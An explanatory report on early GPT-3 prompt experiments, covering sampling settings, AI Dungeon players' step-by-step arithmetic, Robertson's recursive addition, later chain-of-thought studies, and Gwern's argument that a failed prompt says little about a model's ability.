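# Early GPT-3 prompt experiments and the claim that sampling can show an ability but not its absence

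## GPT-3, its published tests and the people who tried other prompts

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The American company OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020. Over the following year, people outside OpenAI repeatedly found that GPT-3 would get a question wrong, then get it right when someone reworded the question. They disagreed about what this showed. The pseudonymous writer Gwern held that the failure was usually the tester's, and made what this report calls the sampling claim, that sampling from a model (having it generate text) can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Critics thought that a system that needs just the right wording to answer a simple question does not understand the question. Some people suspected that the better wording had supplied part of the answer. The dispute interested people who work on AI safety because,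 if Gwern was right, a company about to release a model could not rule out an ability merely because its own tests had failed to find it.

### How GPT-3 produces text

A user types a text, the prompt, and GPT-3 continues it one token at a time. Tokens are chunks of characters, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, put the average at about 0.7 words per token. The network can take in 2,048 tokens at once. One run of the network over the text is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens that could come next. Ordinary software then picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A hundred-token answer takes a hundred forward passes, and its total probability is the product of the separate ones:

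P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

GPT-3 uses the same 96 layers in each pass, however hard the next token is to predict. When a prompt calls for an answer right after the question, the network has only one pass to compute the answer's first token. Putting some working before the answer lets later passes use it, as players of a text game discovered in the summer of 2020.

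How the software picks the token matters too. Temperature is the setting that governs how random the choice is. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the software picks token i with probability

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the right answer has probability 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.69 and 0.31, and at zero the software always picks the right one. A tester who leaves the temperature at 1 will see the wrong answer about four times in ten, even though the network assigns the right answer a higher probability.

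With another setting, best-of ranking, the software draws several whole completions and keeps the one with the highest total probability. This can prevent one unlucky token from spoiling the answer. The ranking uses only the model's own probabilities, so it adds no outside knowledge of the right answer, whereas a person who draws ten answers and keeps the one they know to be correct does add that knowledge. This difference comes up often in arguments about what GPT-3 could do.

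GPT-3 has no separate input for instructions. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages and books, to assign a high probability to whatever token came next. A line such as "Translate French to English" is therefore only the opening of a document, and many documents could open that way. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, stress that the probabilities cover the ways any person might continue the text, including people with no intention of doing the task. The prompt alone has to make clear which task the user means.

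Brown and colleagues themselves found that GPT-3's results depended on the prompt. When they gave it the first sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. Putting three earlier news articles into the prompt fixed this. The prompt also mattered on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Nothing in a bare passage indicates that the next word must be the last, and GPT-3 scored 76.2%. When they recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put several solved ones in front, the score rose to 86.4%. With only one solved exercise it was 72.5%, lower than with none. The weights were the same each time, so the gap of about fourteen points between the highest and lowest scores came from the prompt.

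### How OpenAI tested it

The paper tests GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets under three conditions. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stay fixed in all three conditions. This was new because the usual method at the time was fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on chosen examples, often thousands per task.

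For multiple-choice tasks, the software compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to each option, so GPT-3 did not have to write anything. For open answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial continuations as the text grows. Random sampling therefore can't explain the paper's low scores, though it may well explain some of the failures that outsiders posted online. The wording of the prompts might explain some of the low scores. The paper prints the prompt wording for every task, which allowed outsiders to dispute three of the results in particular.

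**Arithmetic.** The prompts had the form "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", with 2,000 random problems of each kind, and only an exactly correct answer counted. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of the three-digit ones, but only 25–26% of four-digit additions and subtractions and 9–10% of five-digit ones. It got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. The solved examples in the prompt helped, since GPT-3 got only 4% of four-digit additions right without them. Memorization does not explain the successes, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test. Many of the mistakes were failures to carry a one, which people also make in mental arithmetic. The prompts likewise left no room for written working, because the answer had to follow the question immediately.

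**French to English.** This test used BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. GPT-3 scored 21.2 zero-shot, 33.7 one-shot and 39.2 with 64 examples. The zero-shot prompt asked a question ("What is the English translation of…"), while the others set a French sentence beside its English version with an equals sign between them. The rise from 21.2 to 33.7 therefore combines the effects of the example and the new layout. Reynolds and McDonell later reran the test with layouts of their own. Brown and colleagues wrote that few-shot prompts might teach GPT-3 a task from scratch or might only identify one it had already learned, that the answer could vary from task to task, and that translation clearly had to come from the original training.

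In the **Word in Context** (WiC) test, the model must judge whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. One item pairs an outfitter who equips a safari with an outfitter who sells boots. Given 32 solved examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Of the three results, this looks the most like a real inability, because here Brown and colleagues tried a number of other phrasings for the prompt and none did well. They suspected that GPT-3 is generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, perhaps because it reads only from left to right.

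The WiC result held up for some time. Tabasi, Rezaee and Pilehvar (2022) still listed WiC as a task on which existing few-shot methods, including GPT-3's, failed. A year later, Brockman (2023), an engineer at the company behind the writing tool HyperWrite, returned to the original model, which OpenAI sold as Davinci. *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context* reports a score of 60% using ten solved examples that explained what the word meant in each sentence before giving the answer. Two other layouts of the same idea scored 57% and 55%. The 60% is better than chance, though it was measured on the benchmark's development questions rather than its test questions, and it is well below the 69.6% that Brown and colleagues list for a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a far smaller model. "Always been able to" seems a generous description of 60%, but the model could clearly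 do better than its original chance-level score.

### Two ways in

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights, so anyone who wanted to try other prompts needed access to OpenAI's copy. On 11 June 2020 the company opened an API that let outside software send GPT-3 a prompt and receive a completion. The API was in private beta, available by request to customers and for uses that the company approved (OpenAI, 2020). In July, MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* described the company as "drip-feeding" access to selected people. OpenAI (2020) reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications by September, when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. One academic who wanted to test categorical reasoning waited eight months for access and wrote up the first night of using it in *Making GPT-3 Generate 3 of a Kind* (2021).

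People could also reach GPT-3 through a game, AI Dungeon. The player types what a character does and a language model narrates what happens next, so in practice the player can type anything. Nick Walton had built the first version at a student hackathon. His company, Latitude, got early access to GPT-3, and his post *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade* announced a GPT-3 version, Dragon, for paying players. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) gave the price as $10 a month. This was a bargain for anyone stuck in OpenAI's queue, and both enthusiasts and sceptics began using the game to test the model.

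Walton warned them against it. On 2 August 2020, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), he called the game "a poor test of GPT-3's abilities in general" and explained some of what it did behind the scenes. The main differences were these:

| | GPT-3 through the API | Dragon in AI Dungeon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's original training | Fine-tuning on text adventures as well |
| Text in view | 2,048 tokens | About the last 1,000 tokens |
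| Best-of ranking | Available | Not available |
| First reply to a custom prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor |
| Output | As sampled | Some tokens disabled, trailing sentences cut |

Latitude had GPT-2 generate the first reply to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. This interfered with amateur tests of GPT-3, because the obvious way to test a model is to start a fresh session, type a question and read the first reply.

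This may have affected an attempt to repeat one of the best-known early experiments. Zachary Robertson's forum post *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* described getting GPT-3, through AI Dungeon, to add up a list of numbers. A reader with Dragon switched on started a custom game, pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a much poorer answer. Based on Walton's account, that reader may well have been looking at output from GPT-2. Another reader suggested asking repeatedly until a good answer appeared, then building on it. That is a sensible way to get results, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often GPT-3 is right. Robertson was more careful and disclosed two redraws in his full run.

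Fine-tuning could also hide a model's knowledge. When Kokotajlo, a forum writer, asked GPT-3 who various people were, another user recalled trying the same question in AI Dungeon and suspected that the adventure-game training had made the knowledge inaccessible.

Changing several things at once was just as common a problem. In July 2020, a blogger who had been unimpressed by AI Dungeon's answers to some Turing-test-style questions tried again. The post, *GPT-3* (2020), reports better answers after the blogger switched to the Dragon model, lowered the randomness setting and, for some questions, put a few solved examples first. Because the model had also changed, it is hard to tell how much the prompt contributed. The game still answered that an elephant was larger than Venus, and it kept getting similar questions wrong even after similar solved ones. The blogger took this for a large blind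 spot in GPT-3, assuming that the API would do no better.

A failure in the game is fairly weak evidence about GPT-3, because many things besides the model could have caused it. A success is stronger evidence if the player reports how many tries it took and how much the prompt helped.

### The prompt programmers

The people who experimented most seriously with prompts came to treat writing them as a way of programming GPT-3, which is why they were called prompt programmers. They had no journal or conference. Reynolds and McDonell found that the techniques had spread mainly through blogs and social media, among users of the API and AI Dungeon, and their short survey is still a good guide to who was involved.

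Gwern, who had API access from June 2020, published the most comprehensive collection of GPT-3's output, from poetry and parody to cleaned-up PDF text, with long notes on how to get it. Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist in San Francisco, wrote about how the context in a prompt affects the quality of GPT-3's writing. Robertson worked on mathematics, using a dialogue that led GPT-3 through a problem in parts. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid did much the same through AI Dungeon, and also got the game's characters to check candidate answers by brute force. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell turned the folk knowledge into a paper in February 2021. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of the field, lists Reynolds and McDonell among the first to use the term "prompt engineering".

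## How AI Dungeon players got GPT-3 to work in steps

The prompt programmers' most important discovery was about arithmetic. Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right when it had to answer immediately after the question. In July 2020, AI Dungeon players noticed that a character in the game could solve problems of this kind if they first got the character to talk through the working. Academics later named this step-by-step prompting "chain of thought". The discovery is probably the best single piece of evidence that sampling can show an ability but not its absence, because the players overcame part of a weakness found in OpenAI's own tests just by changing the prompt.

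### Sums in a fantasy game

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* dates the discovery that GPT-3 could work in steps to July 2020 and credits early users of the API and AI Dungeon, some of whom were posting on the video-game board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. These users set up a fictional conversation between the player and a character, then had the character work through a problem one piece at a time. One such character was Holo, a wolf-girl from a Japanese animated series. According to Gwern's *GPT-3 Creative Fiction*, GPT-3 would fail a simple maths problem in a single step but solve it as a dialogue with Holo.

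People who saw these posts at the time weren't sure whether to believe them. *Collection of GPT-3 results* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020), a list begun on 18 July, included an image-board post in which a player gave a character fake wolf ears and asked her to explain formal logic. She used the ears in her example. Sotala warned that the post could be fake and admitted having trouble believing it, even after seeing everything else on the list. This doubt was reasonable, since the post was anonymous and the game lets players regenerate any reply they dislike.

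The Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted similar dialogues. Reynolds and McDonell cite two of these posts, *Seems to work* and *Teaching GPT-3 to do a brute force 'for loop' checking answers*. In a brute-force search, a program tries candidate answers one by one and checks each. To find the number whose square is 169, for example, it could square 11, then 12, then 13, and stop there. This method suits a model that is better at checking answers than at finding them, as GPT-3 seems to have been. Reynolds and McDonell observed that it was much more reliable at noticing errors in a passage than at writing a passage without any.

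The idea spread to other problems, including parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. When Gwern tested parity with solved examples, GPT-3's probabilities for the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50, however many examples the prompt contained. The *Bibliography* of Gwern's page lists two tweets by people who tried it in steps. One of them, inspired by an AI Dungeon example, had to explain both what parity was and how to calculate it (count the 1s), and then got "decent results". The other invented a notation for handling the digits in pairs and reported that GPT-3 almost got it right. A tester who had seen only the 50:50 probabilities would reasonably have concluded that GPT-3 had no grasp of parity.

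The exact order of events is uncertain. Reynolds and McDonell give only the year 2020 for KaryoKleptid's posts and for Zachary Robertson's forum post on adding up a list. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of a later magazine article, dates Robertson's presentation of the work to September. The descriptions of the 4chan games are second-hand, and none gives the number of failed attempts. Robertson's experiment is much easier to assess because his post reproduces the dialogue and links to a notebook and the original game sessions.

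### Robertson's list

In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, Robertson tried to get GPT-3 to add up a list recursively. A recursive procedure handles one item, then applies itself to the rest. Robertson first asked GPT-3 how to do this and mentioned that the answer had two steps.

GPT-3's first explanation was poor. It said to take the item from the first step, put it into the second step and repeat until you run out of items. When Robertson asked for more detail, GPT-3 described the first step as an empty list, then agreed that the procedure took an item from this list. Robertson asked how anyone could select an item from an empty list, and GPT-3 answered that you can't and that the program would crash. Invited to try again, it proposed keeping a running result that starts at zero and going through the list. Robertson called this good, although the new version added the result to itself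 on each pass and described a loop instead of a recursion. It did contain the running total that the final procedure needed.

The procedure still needed a way to take one item off the list. GPT-3's first answer was to split the list in half. Robertson objected that the size of the pieces would then depend on the length of the list, a problem for a model with a poor memory. GPT-3's next answer was to split it into three pieces. Robertson replied that this was worse, that the procedure needed only one item, and finally that it could split off the item at position zero. GPT-3's reply was enthusiastic agreement, but much of the design was Robertson's by this point.

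GPT-3 then failed to carry out the procedure when Robertson asked for all of it at once. It began an attempt, then broke off and wrote a question about what had happened. It did better with smaller requests, correctly giving 7 as the first digit of the list [7, 4, 9] and [4, 9] as the rest. For the next list, it wrote that it couldn't find the rest, then produced the explanation, the repeated question and the right answer by itself.

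Robertson's solution was to use two separate instances of GPT-3, each with its own text. The first instance removed the head of the list, meaning its first item. The second held the running total and added the head to it. Robertson passed the results between them by hand. The full run on the list 9, 3, 4, 5 went like this:

| List | Head, from the first instance | Sum, from the second instance |
|---|---|---|
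| 9, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 + 5 = 21 |

The total is right. Robertson drew again twice during the run, both times because GPT-3 had produced something that wasn't an answer.

In an earlier attempt, the adding instance gave 0 plus 4 as 5, and Robertson had to correct it and ask again. Larger numbers were harder. Asked for 455 plus 38, GPT-3 once repeated an old question instead of answering. Another time it answered 483 and wrote that it had remembered to carry, but it hadn't, and the correct answer is 493. After Robertson explained that 8 plus 5 is 13, GPT-3 correctly added 278 and 56, and 245 and 76. For 115 plus 23, it then carried a 1 when there was nothing to carry and answered 1241. Robertson thought it had almost learned to carry and then overdone it.

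The successful run is a good demonstration that GPT-3 could take part in a procedure longer than one answer, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-3's arithmetic. Every sum in the run is easy, and Brown and colleagues had already found that GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right with a few-shot prompt. Robertson also did not report how often GPT-3 would have added up the same list correctly if simply asked. Robertson told readers that finding the right prompts was not trivial and that giving up had been tempting several times.

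### Why written steps help

Long multiplication shows why the extra forward passes matter. To multiply 23 by 47, a person would usually work out 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 1,081. If GPT-3 must answer immediately, it has to do the equivalent of all this in one pass. Writing down 920 and 161 first leaves it only a fairly easy addition.

Gwern notes that a model like GPT-3 has to use its own output as working memory, because it carries no internal state from one token to the next beyond what it can recompute from the text. Reynolds and McDonell compare this to using scratch paper in an exam. They suspected that having no scratch paper partly explained GPT-3's results on a large multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where it scored barely above guessing in some sections.

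Gwern guesses that GPT-3 doesn't write out its working unless asked because people seldom do so in the text it learned from. A web page that poses a sum usually gives the answer next. If he is right, GPT-3 fails because it was trained to predict such pages and imitates them accurately, so it answers immediately even when it can't compute the answer in time.

Gwern also offers a toy model of the effect. Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that the model gets each step right with probability P, and that one mistake ruins everything after it. The chance of a correct final answer is then:

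P(correct) = Pⁿ

If a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each step right, it will solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a 0.99 chance, it will succeed about 95% of the time. The gap widens on longer problems, with success rates of 12% and 82% over twenty steps. A modest improvement on each step can therefore make it look as if a new ability has suddenly appeared. Gwern argues that writing out the steps produces this improvement by replacing one hard task with several easier ones, and that getting the same gain from a larger model might require one more than ten times the size.

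The formula also shows when step-by-step prompting won't help. If a model gets a problem right with probability D when it answers directly, writing out n steps helps only if Pⁿ is greater than D. GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplication problems right when it answered directly. If the written version takes six steps, each step has to be right more than about 81% of the time to beat that, because 0.81⁶ is roughly 0.29. A small model that gets every third step wrong would do worse by writing out the steps. This fits Gwern's observation that the technique seemed to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the network). GPT-3 has 175 billion.

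In the toy model, nobody catches mistakes, but in the real transcripts Robertson caught several. In the successful run, GPT-3 produced about eight useful outputs (four heads and four sums) and two non-answers, which were redrawn. If that small sample were representative, P would be 0.8, and GPT-3 would get through eight steps without a redraw only about 17% of the time. The two redraws therefore matter a good deal to the question of what GPT-3 could do by itself.

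### Removing the human guide

KaryoKleptid and Robertson both steered GPT-3 interactively. Reynolds and McDonell pointed out in February 2021 that nobody can do this for a benchmark of several thousand questions. They thought GPT-3 had already learned many procedures for solving problems, so the prompt only had to get it to use one. A general phrase after the question might be enough, such as "For a problem like this," or "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They called this a metaprompt, because it leads the model to write more specific instructions for itself.

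If GPT-3 gives an answer early, the text that follows will tend to justify it, whatever it is. For multiple-choice questions, they therefore suggested a phrase such as "Let's consider each of these answer choices", which delays the choice. Software also has to find the final answer in a long and unpredictable passage. To make this easier, they had the software monitor, after every token, the probability GPT-3 assigned to the words "Thus, the correct answer is". When that probability peaked, the software stopped the text and inserted the words itself.

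Their own worked example of the splitting phrase ends in a wrong answer. The question defines f(x) = x*x and asks for f(f(3)). Since f(3) is 9, the answer is f(9), which is 81. GPT-3 wrote:

f(f(3)) = f(3*3) = 3*3*3 = 27

It then added that f(3) is 9, which is correct, and concluded that f(f(3)) is 27. The second line contained the information needed to correct the first, but GPT-3 had already given its answer. The example illustrates the warning about early verdicts better than the technique. Reynolds and McDonell presented it without comment, and one of the two later wrote that they had at first assumed the answer was correct and that months passed before anyone pointed out the mistake.

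A wrong answer in one example doesn't refute the idea. The more serious limitation is that Reynolds and McDonell gave no success rates for their step-by-step prompts. They measured translation, but for reasoning they offered only a handful of examples produced at a temperature of zero. By early 2021 there was a good explanation of why written steps should help and a collection of encouraging transcripts, but little measurement.

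### The measurements

Academic groups supplied these over the next fifteen months. In *Show Your Work* (November 2021), Nye and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language models to write out intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad, for long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting what a computer program would do. They also tried few-shot prompts without fine-tuning. On polynomials, a 137-billion-parameter model went from about 9% correct with direct answers to about 20% with a scratchpad.

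Wei and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), used prompts alone. For most of their arithmetic tests, they wrote eight solved examples that included the reasoning and compared them with the same examples giving only the answers. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps. They also ran two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra forward passes but nothing useful to read. In the other, the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than answering directly, which suggests that the benefit came from the content of the steps and that the steps had to come first.

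Kojima and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), dropped the solved examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. Here are the main results from the latter two papers:

| Study | Model | Test | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
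| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith, easier word problems | 17.7% | 78.7% |

Kojima and colleagues also compared different phrases on MultiArith. Reynolds and McDonell's "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" scored 72.2%, not far behind the best phrase, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. So the 2021 phrase did work, even though Reynolds and McDonell had illustrated it with a failure.

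The jump from 17.7% to 78.7% came from text-davinci-002, however, which is not the model people were using in the summer of 2020. OpenAI sold it under the GPT-3 name, but had built it on a newer network trained on computer code as well as ordinary text, and had then fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Either change could make a model better at working in steps, because code is full of explicit procedures and a model trained to follow instructions is more likely to treat "let's think step by step" as an instruction. The jump therefore doesn't measure what the 2020 model could already do.

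Kojima and colleagues also tested the original model, whose accuracy on MultiArith rose from about 3% to about 20% when prompted to work in steps. This supports the players' basic claim that the first GPT-3 had more arithmetical ability than its direct answers indicated, but that ability was much smaller than the famous 2022 results suggest. Those results, which some people cite as proof of what GPT-3 could already do in 2020, mostly reflect later training.

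### Who deserves the credit

Gwern has long maintained that the players were the first to get GPT-3 to work in steps. By his account, GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the technique widely in 2020, and it was then "rediscovered" repeatedly, first by EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and then by several academic teams with their own names for it. The claim reached a larger audience in April 2026, when The Atlantic published *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'* by the journalist Alex Reisner. In his summary of the article, Reisner is blunter than Gwern, writing that AI companies claim their chatbots can reason, but the industry is just copying a trick that gamers invented on 4chan. According to Lara Translate, Robertson, by then a doctoral student at Stanford, barely remembered the episode and wasn't interested in fame.

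Gwern and Reisner seem to be right about who came first, at least in getting a large language model to do this with nothing but a prompt. The broader idea of giving a neural network room to reason in sequence is older, and Reynolds and McDonell cite earlier researchers who had tried to achieve it with specially designed networks. Reynolds and McDonell also credited KaryoKleptid and Robertson by name, but not the 4chan players, perhaps because they had posted anonymously. Kojima and colleagues in turn credited Reynolds and McDonell for the splitting phrase.

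"Just copying" goes too far, though, because the players had no success rates, no controls and no way of knowing which models the technique would work on. Companies have also since trained models on written reasoning, which no player could have done. Gwern describes this as standard practice by 2023 and responsible for large gains. Because of such training, the models that companies now sell as reasoning models write long passages of working without a player prompting them to.

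Reisner's article, as Lara Translate reports it, also claims that a model that writes out steps is imitating the worked solutions in its training text, and so is simulating reasoning instead of doing it. This claim is separate from the question of credit, and the technique's humble origins are not evidence for or against it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes how the evidence keeps shifting. Reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then researchers at the Santa Fe Institute showed that such models could do well on carefully designed reasoning puzzles by using superficial shortcuts.

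The 4chan players of 2020 got their results by staging a conversation. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 444* that researchers at Google, the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and concluded that their written working also resembles a conversation, among several voices with different personalities and expertise. The researchers also concluded that this variety helps explain why the models reason better.

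### How far models still need the steps

Newer models can do more in a single pass than GPT-3 could, so they need written steps for fewer problems. Woodruff and colleagues tried to measure how much models can do without those steps in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They expressed a problem's difficulty as the time a person would need to solve it. According to Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a leading model answering without written steps has about an even chance of solving a problem that would take a person three minutes.

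A three-minute problem is much longer than the two-digit multiplications GPT-3 usually got wrong, but much shorter than the problems models can solve when they write out their working. The Olympiad gives contestants four and a half hours for three problems, or an hour and a half for each. A tester who forbade written working in 2026 would therefore underestimate a model by a wide margin. OpenAI's arithmetic prompts also underestimated GPT-3 in 2020, but by less.

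## The prompt programmers' case that a failed prompt says little

Gwern concluded from results like the step-by-step arithmetic that GPT-3 usually had more ability than any one prompt brought out, so a failed prompt was poor evidence that an ability was missing. He was posting this on Twitter by 18 July 2020, when a commenter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quoted his reminder to users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that he had eventually found working prompts and settings for the overwhelming majority of tasks GPT-3 had failed, and that "the failure was mine".

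The sentence is also a heading on Gwern's page about GPT-3, where he is more critical of other people and writes that when someone shows him a failure of GPT-3, that person is usually at fault. The claim dates from July 2020, but he kept revising the page for years, and some of the examples around it are from 2021 or later.

Arram Sabeti took the same view in *GPT-3*, a July 2020 post about fiction, writing that a failure only proves that your prompt didn't work.

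### What the claim says

Gwern writes, "The question is not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works." One working prompt is enough to show that GPT-3 can do something, but to show that it can't, a tester would have to establish that no prompt works. A prompt can contain up to 2,048 tokens, each chosen from about 50,000, so there are roughly 10^9,600 possible prompts, and nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of them.

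When Gwern asked GPT-3 for new variations on "Jabberwocky", it kept reproducing chunks of Lewis Carroll's original under every setting he tried, even after he wrote in new lines about the sword bouncing off the monster. Another user, Murat, got GPT-3 to write something new by interrupting the poem with shouts like those in a dance song.

Taken literally, both of Gwern's sentences are too strong. "Any prompt" can't include a prompt that contains the answer, or GPT-3 would pass every test. A single success also doesn't prove much if guessing would often produce it, as with yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time. The claim is more defensible if success means beating chance over a reasonable number of questions, with a prompt that doesn't give away the answer.

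### Why a model would answer worse than it can

GPT-3 learned from text by experts, children, comedians, cranks and people typing in a hurry, and a short prompt rarely shows which kind of person is writing. If the most likely writer would get the answer wrong or make a joke, then a wrong answer or a joke is a good continuation by the standard used in training.

Gwern suggests imagining that the prompt arrived by email from a stranger, with no explanation. Someone who received "how many eyes does a horse have" might well take it for a riddle. If GPT-3 answers with a knock-knock joke, Gwern thinks the tester should rewrite the prompt. He also warns against typos, because people who write carelessly tend to continue carelessly.

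Sabeti tested this idea with stories. Each prompt gave the same invented title and author, "They Come From The Earth" by John Vickersonik, and only the line above them changed. One version introduced an award-winning short story, another a story from fanfiction.net, and two more fell in between. Sabeti kept the first five stories from each prompt and left out a total of four outputs that weren't stories, including a summary and a copyright notice. The award-winning prompt produced more polished sentences, and the fan-fiction prompt more spelling and grammar mistakes.

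Twenty stories are weak evidence about literary quality, especially when the judge has predicted the result. The spelling mistakes are more persuasive. Naming a website in the prompt presumably didn't remove GPT-3's ability to spell, so a tester who saw only the fan fiction would have underestimated that ability.

The same reasoning applies to one of the best-known failures. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker asked how many eyes various things have. GPT-3 was right about giraffes and spiders, but it answered that a foot has two eyes and that the sun has one. Critics kept linking to this as proof that GPT-3 was stupid, which annoyed Gwern. If every earlier question in a quiz got a straight answer, the next one is likely to get one too, even if it is silly. Gwern's remedy was to tell GPT-3 in the prompt not to answer nonsense questions.

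A user called rictic wrote a prompt that got GPT-3 to dismiss nonsense with "Yo be real". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, added three examples and the option of answering "I don't know", and reported every question he ran. With his version, GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to several easy ones. Some of the "I don't know" answers may have been accurate, because when Davis reran a subset of the questions with rictic's original prompt, GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had declined. A prompt programmer could correctly object that Davis tried only two prompts, but could make a similar objection after any number of failures.

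### The child and the survey

Gwern compares testing GPT-3 to giving a child an IQ test. A psychologist first builds rapport and checks whether the child is frightened, bored or struggling with the language. A child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose, but it is hard to ace the test by accident. Gwern calls it malpractice to treat such a child's score as meaningful.

The comparison is right about the asymmetry, since a low score has many possible causes and a high one has few, but it is weaker in other respects. Accidental success is fairly easy if the tester can redraw. With four options and ten random tries, a guesser is right at least once about 94% of the time. Psychologists also put the child at ease without rewriting the questions, and they accept a low score once the child is calm and cooperative. Prompt programmers rewrite the questions and sometimes explain the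 method.

Gwern also compares GPT-3's absurd answers to those people give in surveys. The blogger Scott Alexander coined the term "lizardman constant" for the small share of people who will agree to almost anything. About 4% of respondents may endorse the claim that lizard people rule the earth, and some people answer yes when asked whether they have had a fatal heart attack. Many defend such answers when researchers challenge them. Nobody concludes that these people are mere pattern-matching machines, so Gwern thinks critics shouldn't conclude this about GPT-3 from a few absurd answers.

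This is a good reply to anyone who treats one silly answer as decisive, but it is weaker against someone who reports that GPT-3 fails most of the time, because the survey errors run at around 4 or 5%. We also have plenty of evidence from outside the survey that the respondents know they are alive, whereas the critics dispute this kind of background evidence for GPT-3.

### Short context and poor prompts

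Gwern's rule of thumb is that most of GPT-3's errors come from one of four causes: too short a context, a poor prompt, the way tokens encode text, or random sampling. The current version of the passage cites a 2021 paper, but he was already blaming prompts and sampling settings in July 2020.

GPT-3 can't use any text outside its context window of 2,048 tokens. In a long story, the opening eventually falls outside the window, and GPT-3 may then contradict it. Solved examples in the prompt also take up space. Gwern gives the example of Russian. GPT-3's list of tokens has few pieces of Cyrillic, so in the worst case each letter takes two tokens, and the whole window holds fewer than 190 words. GPT-3 would struggle to write well with so little text to work from, however much Russian it had learned. But Russian made up only about 0.18% of its training data, so it may simply have been bad at Russian.

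Poor prompts cause trouble because they don't make clear what kind of text should follow. When Gwern asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 would start one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. He fixed this by writing the first two or three sentences of a parody. GPT-3 finished it and then produced dozens more.

Gwern's best measured example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. He writes that a better prompt raises GPT-3 from below chance to above 70%. The lower score was 49.4%, only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and the higher figure also needs some qualification.

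Brockman mentions that an engineer at his company had got GPT-3 to do the task during the beta with "a bit of a think-through step". In a run of this kind from 1 August 2020, GPT-3 first supplied a synonym for the word in each sentence. For "We added a new rosebush to our rose bed", it offered "garden" or "yard". A second prompt began with eight solved comparisons, then attributed one synonym to Tom and the other to Jerry. GPT-3 had to judge whether the two men were basically saying the same thing.

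GPT-3 got 69.3% of the 638 development questions right. It scored 71.6% on nouns, which implies about 65% on verbs. Gwern's "above 70%" fits the nouns but is slightly too high for the whole test, unless he meant another run. Notes in the code also record an overall score of about 67%, apparently from an earlier version, so the programmer probably adjusted the prompt on the same questions used to score it.

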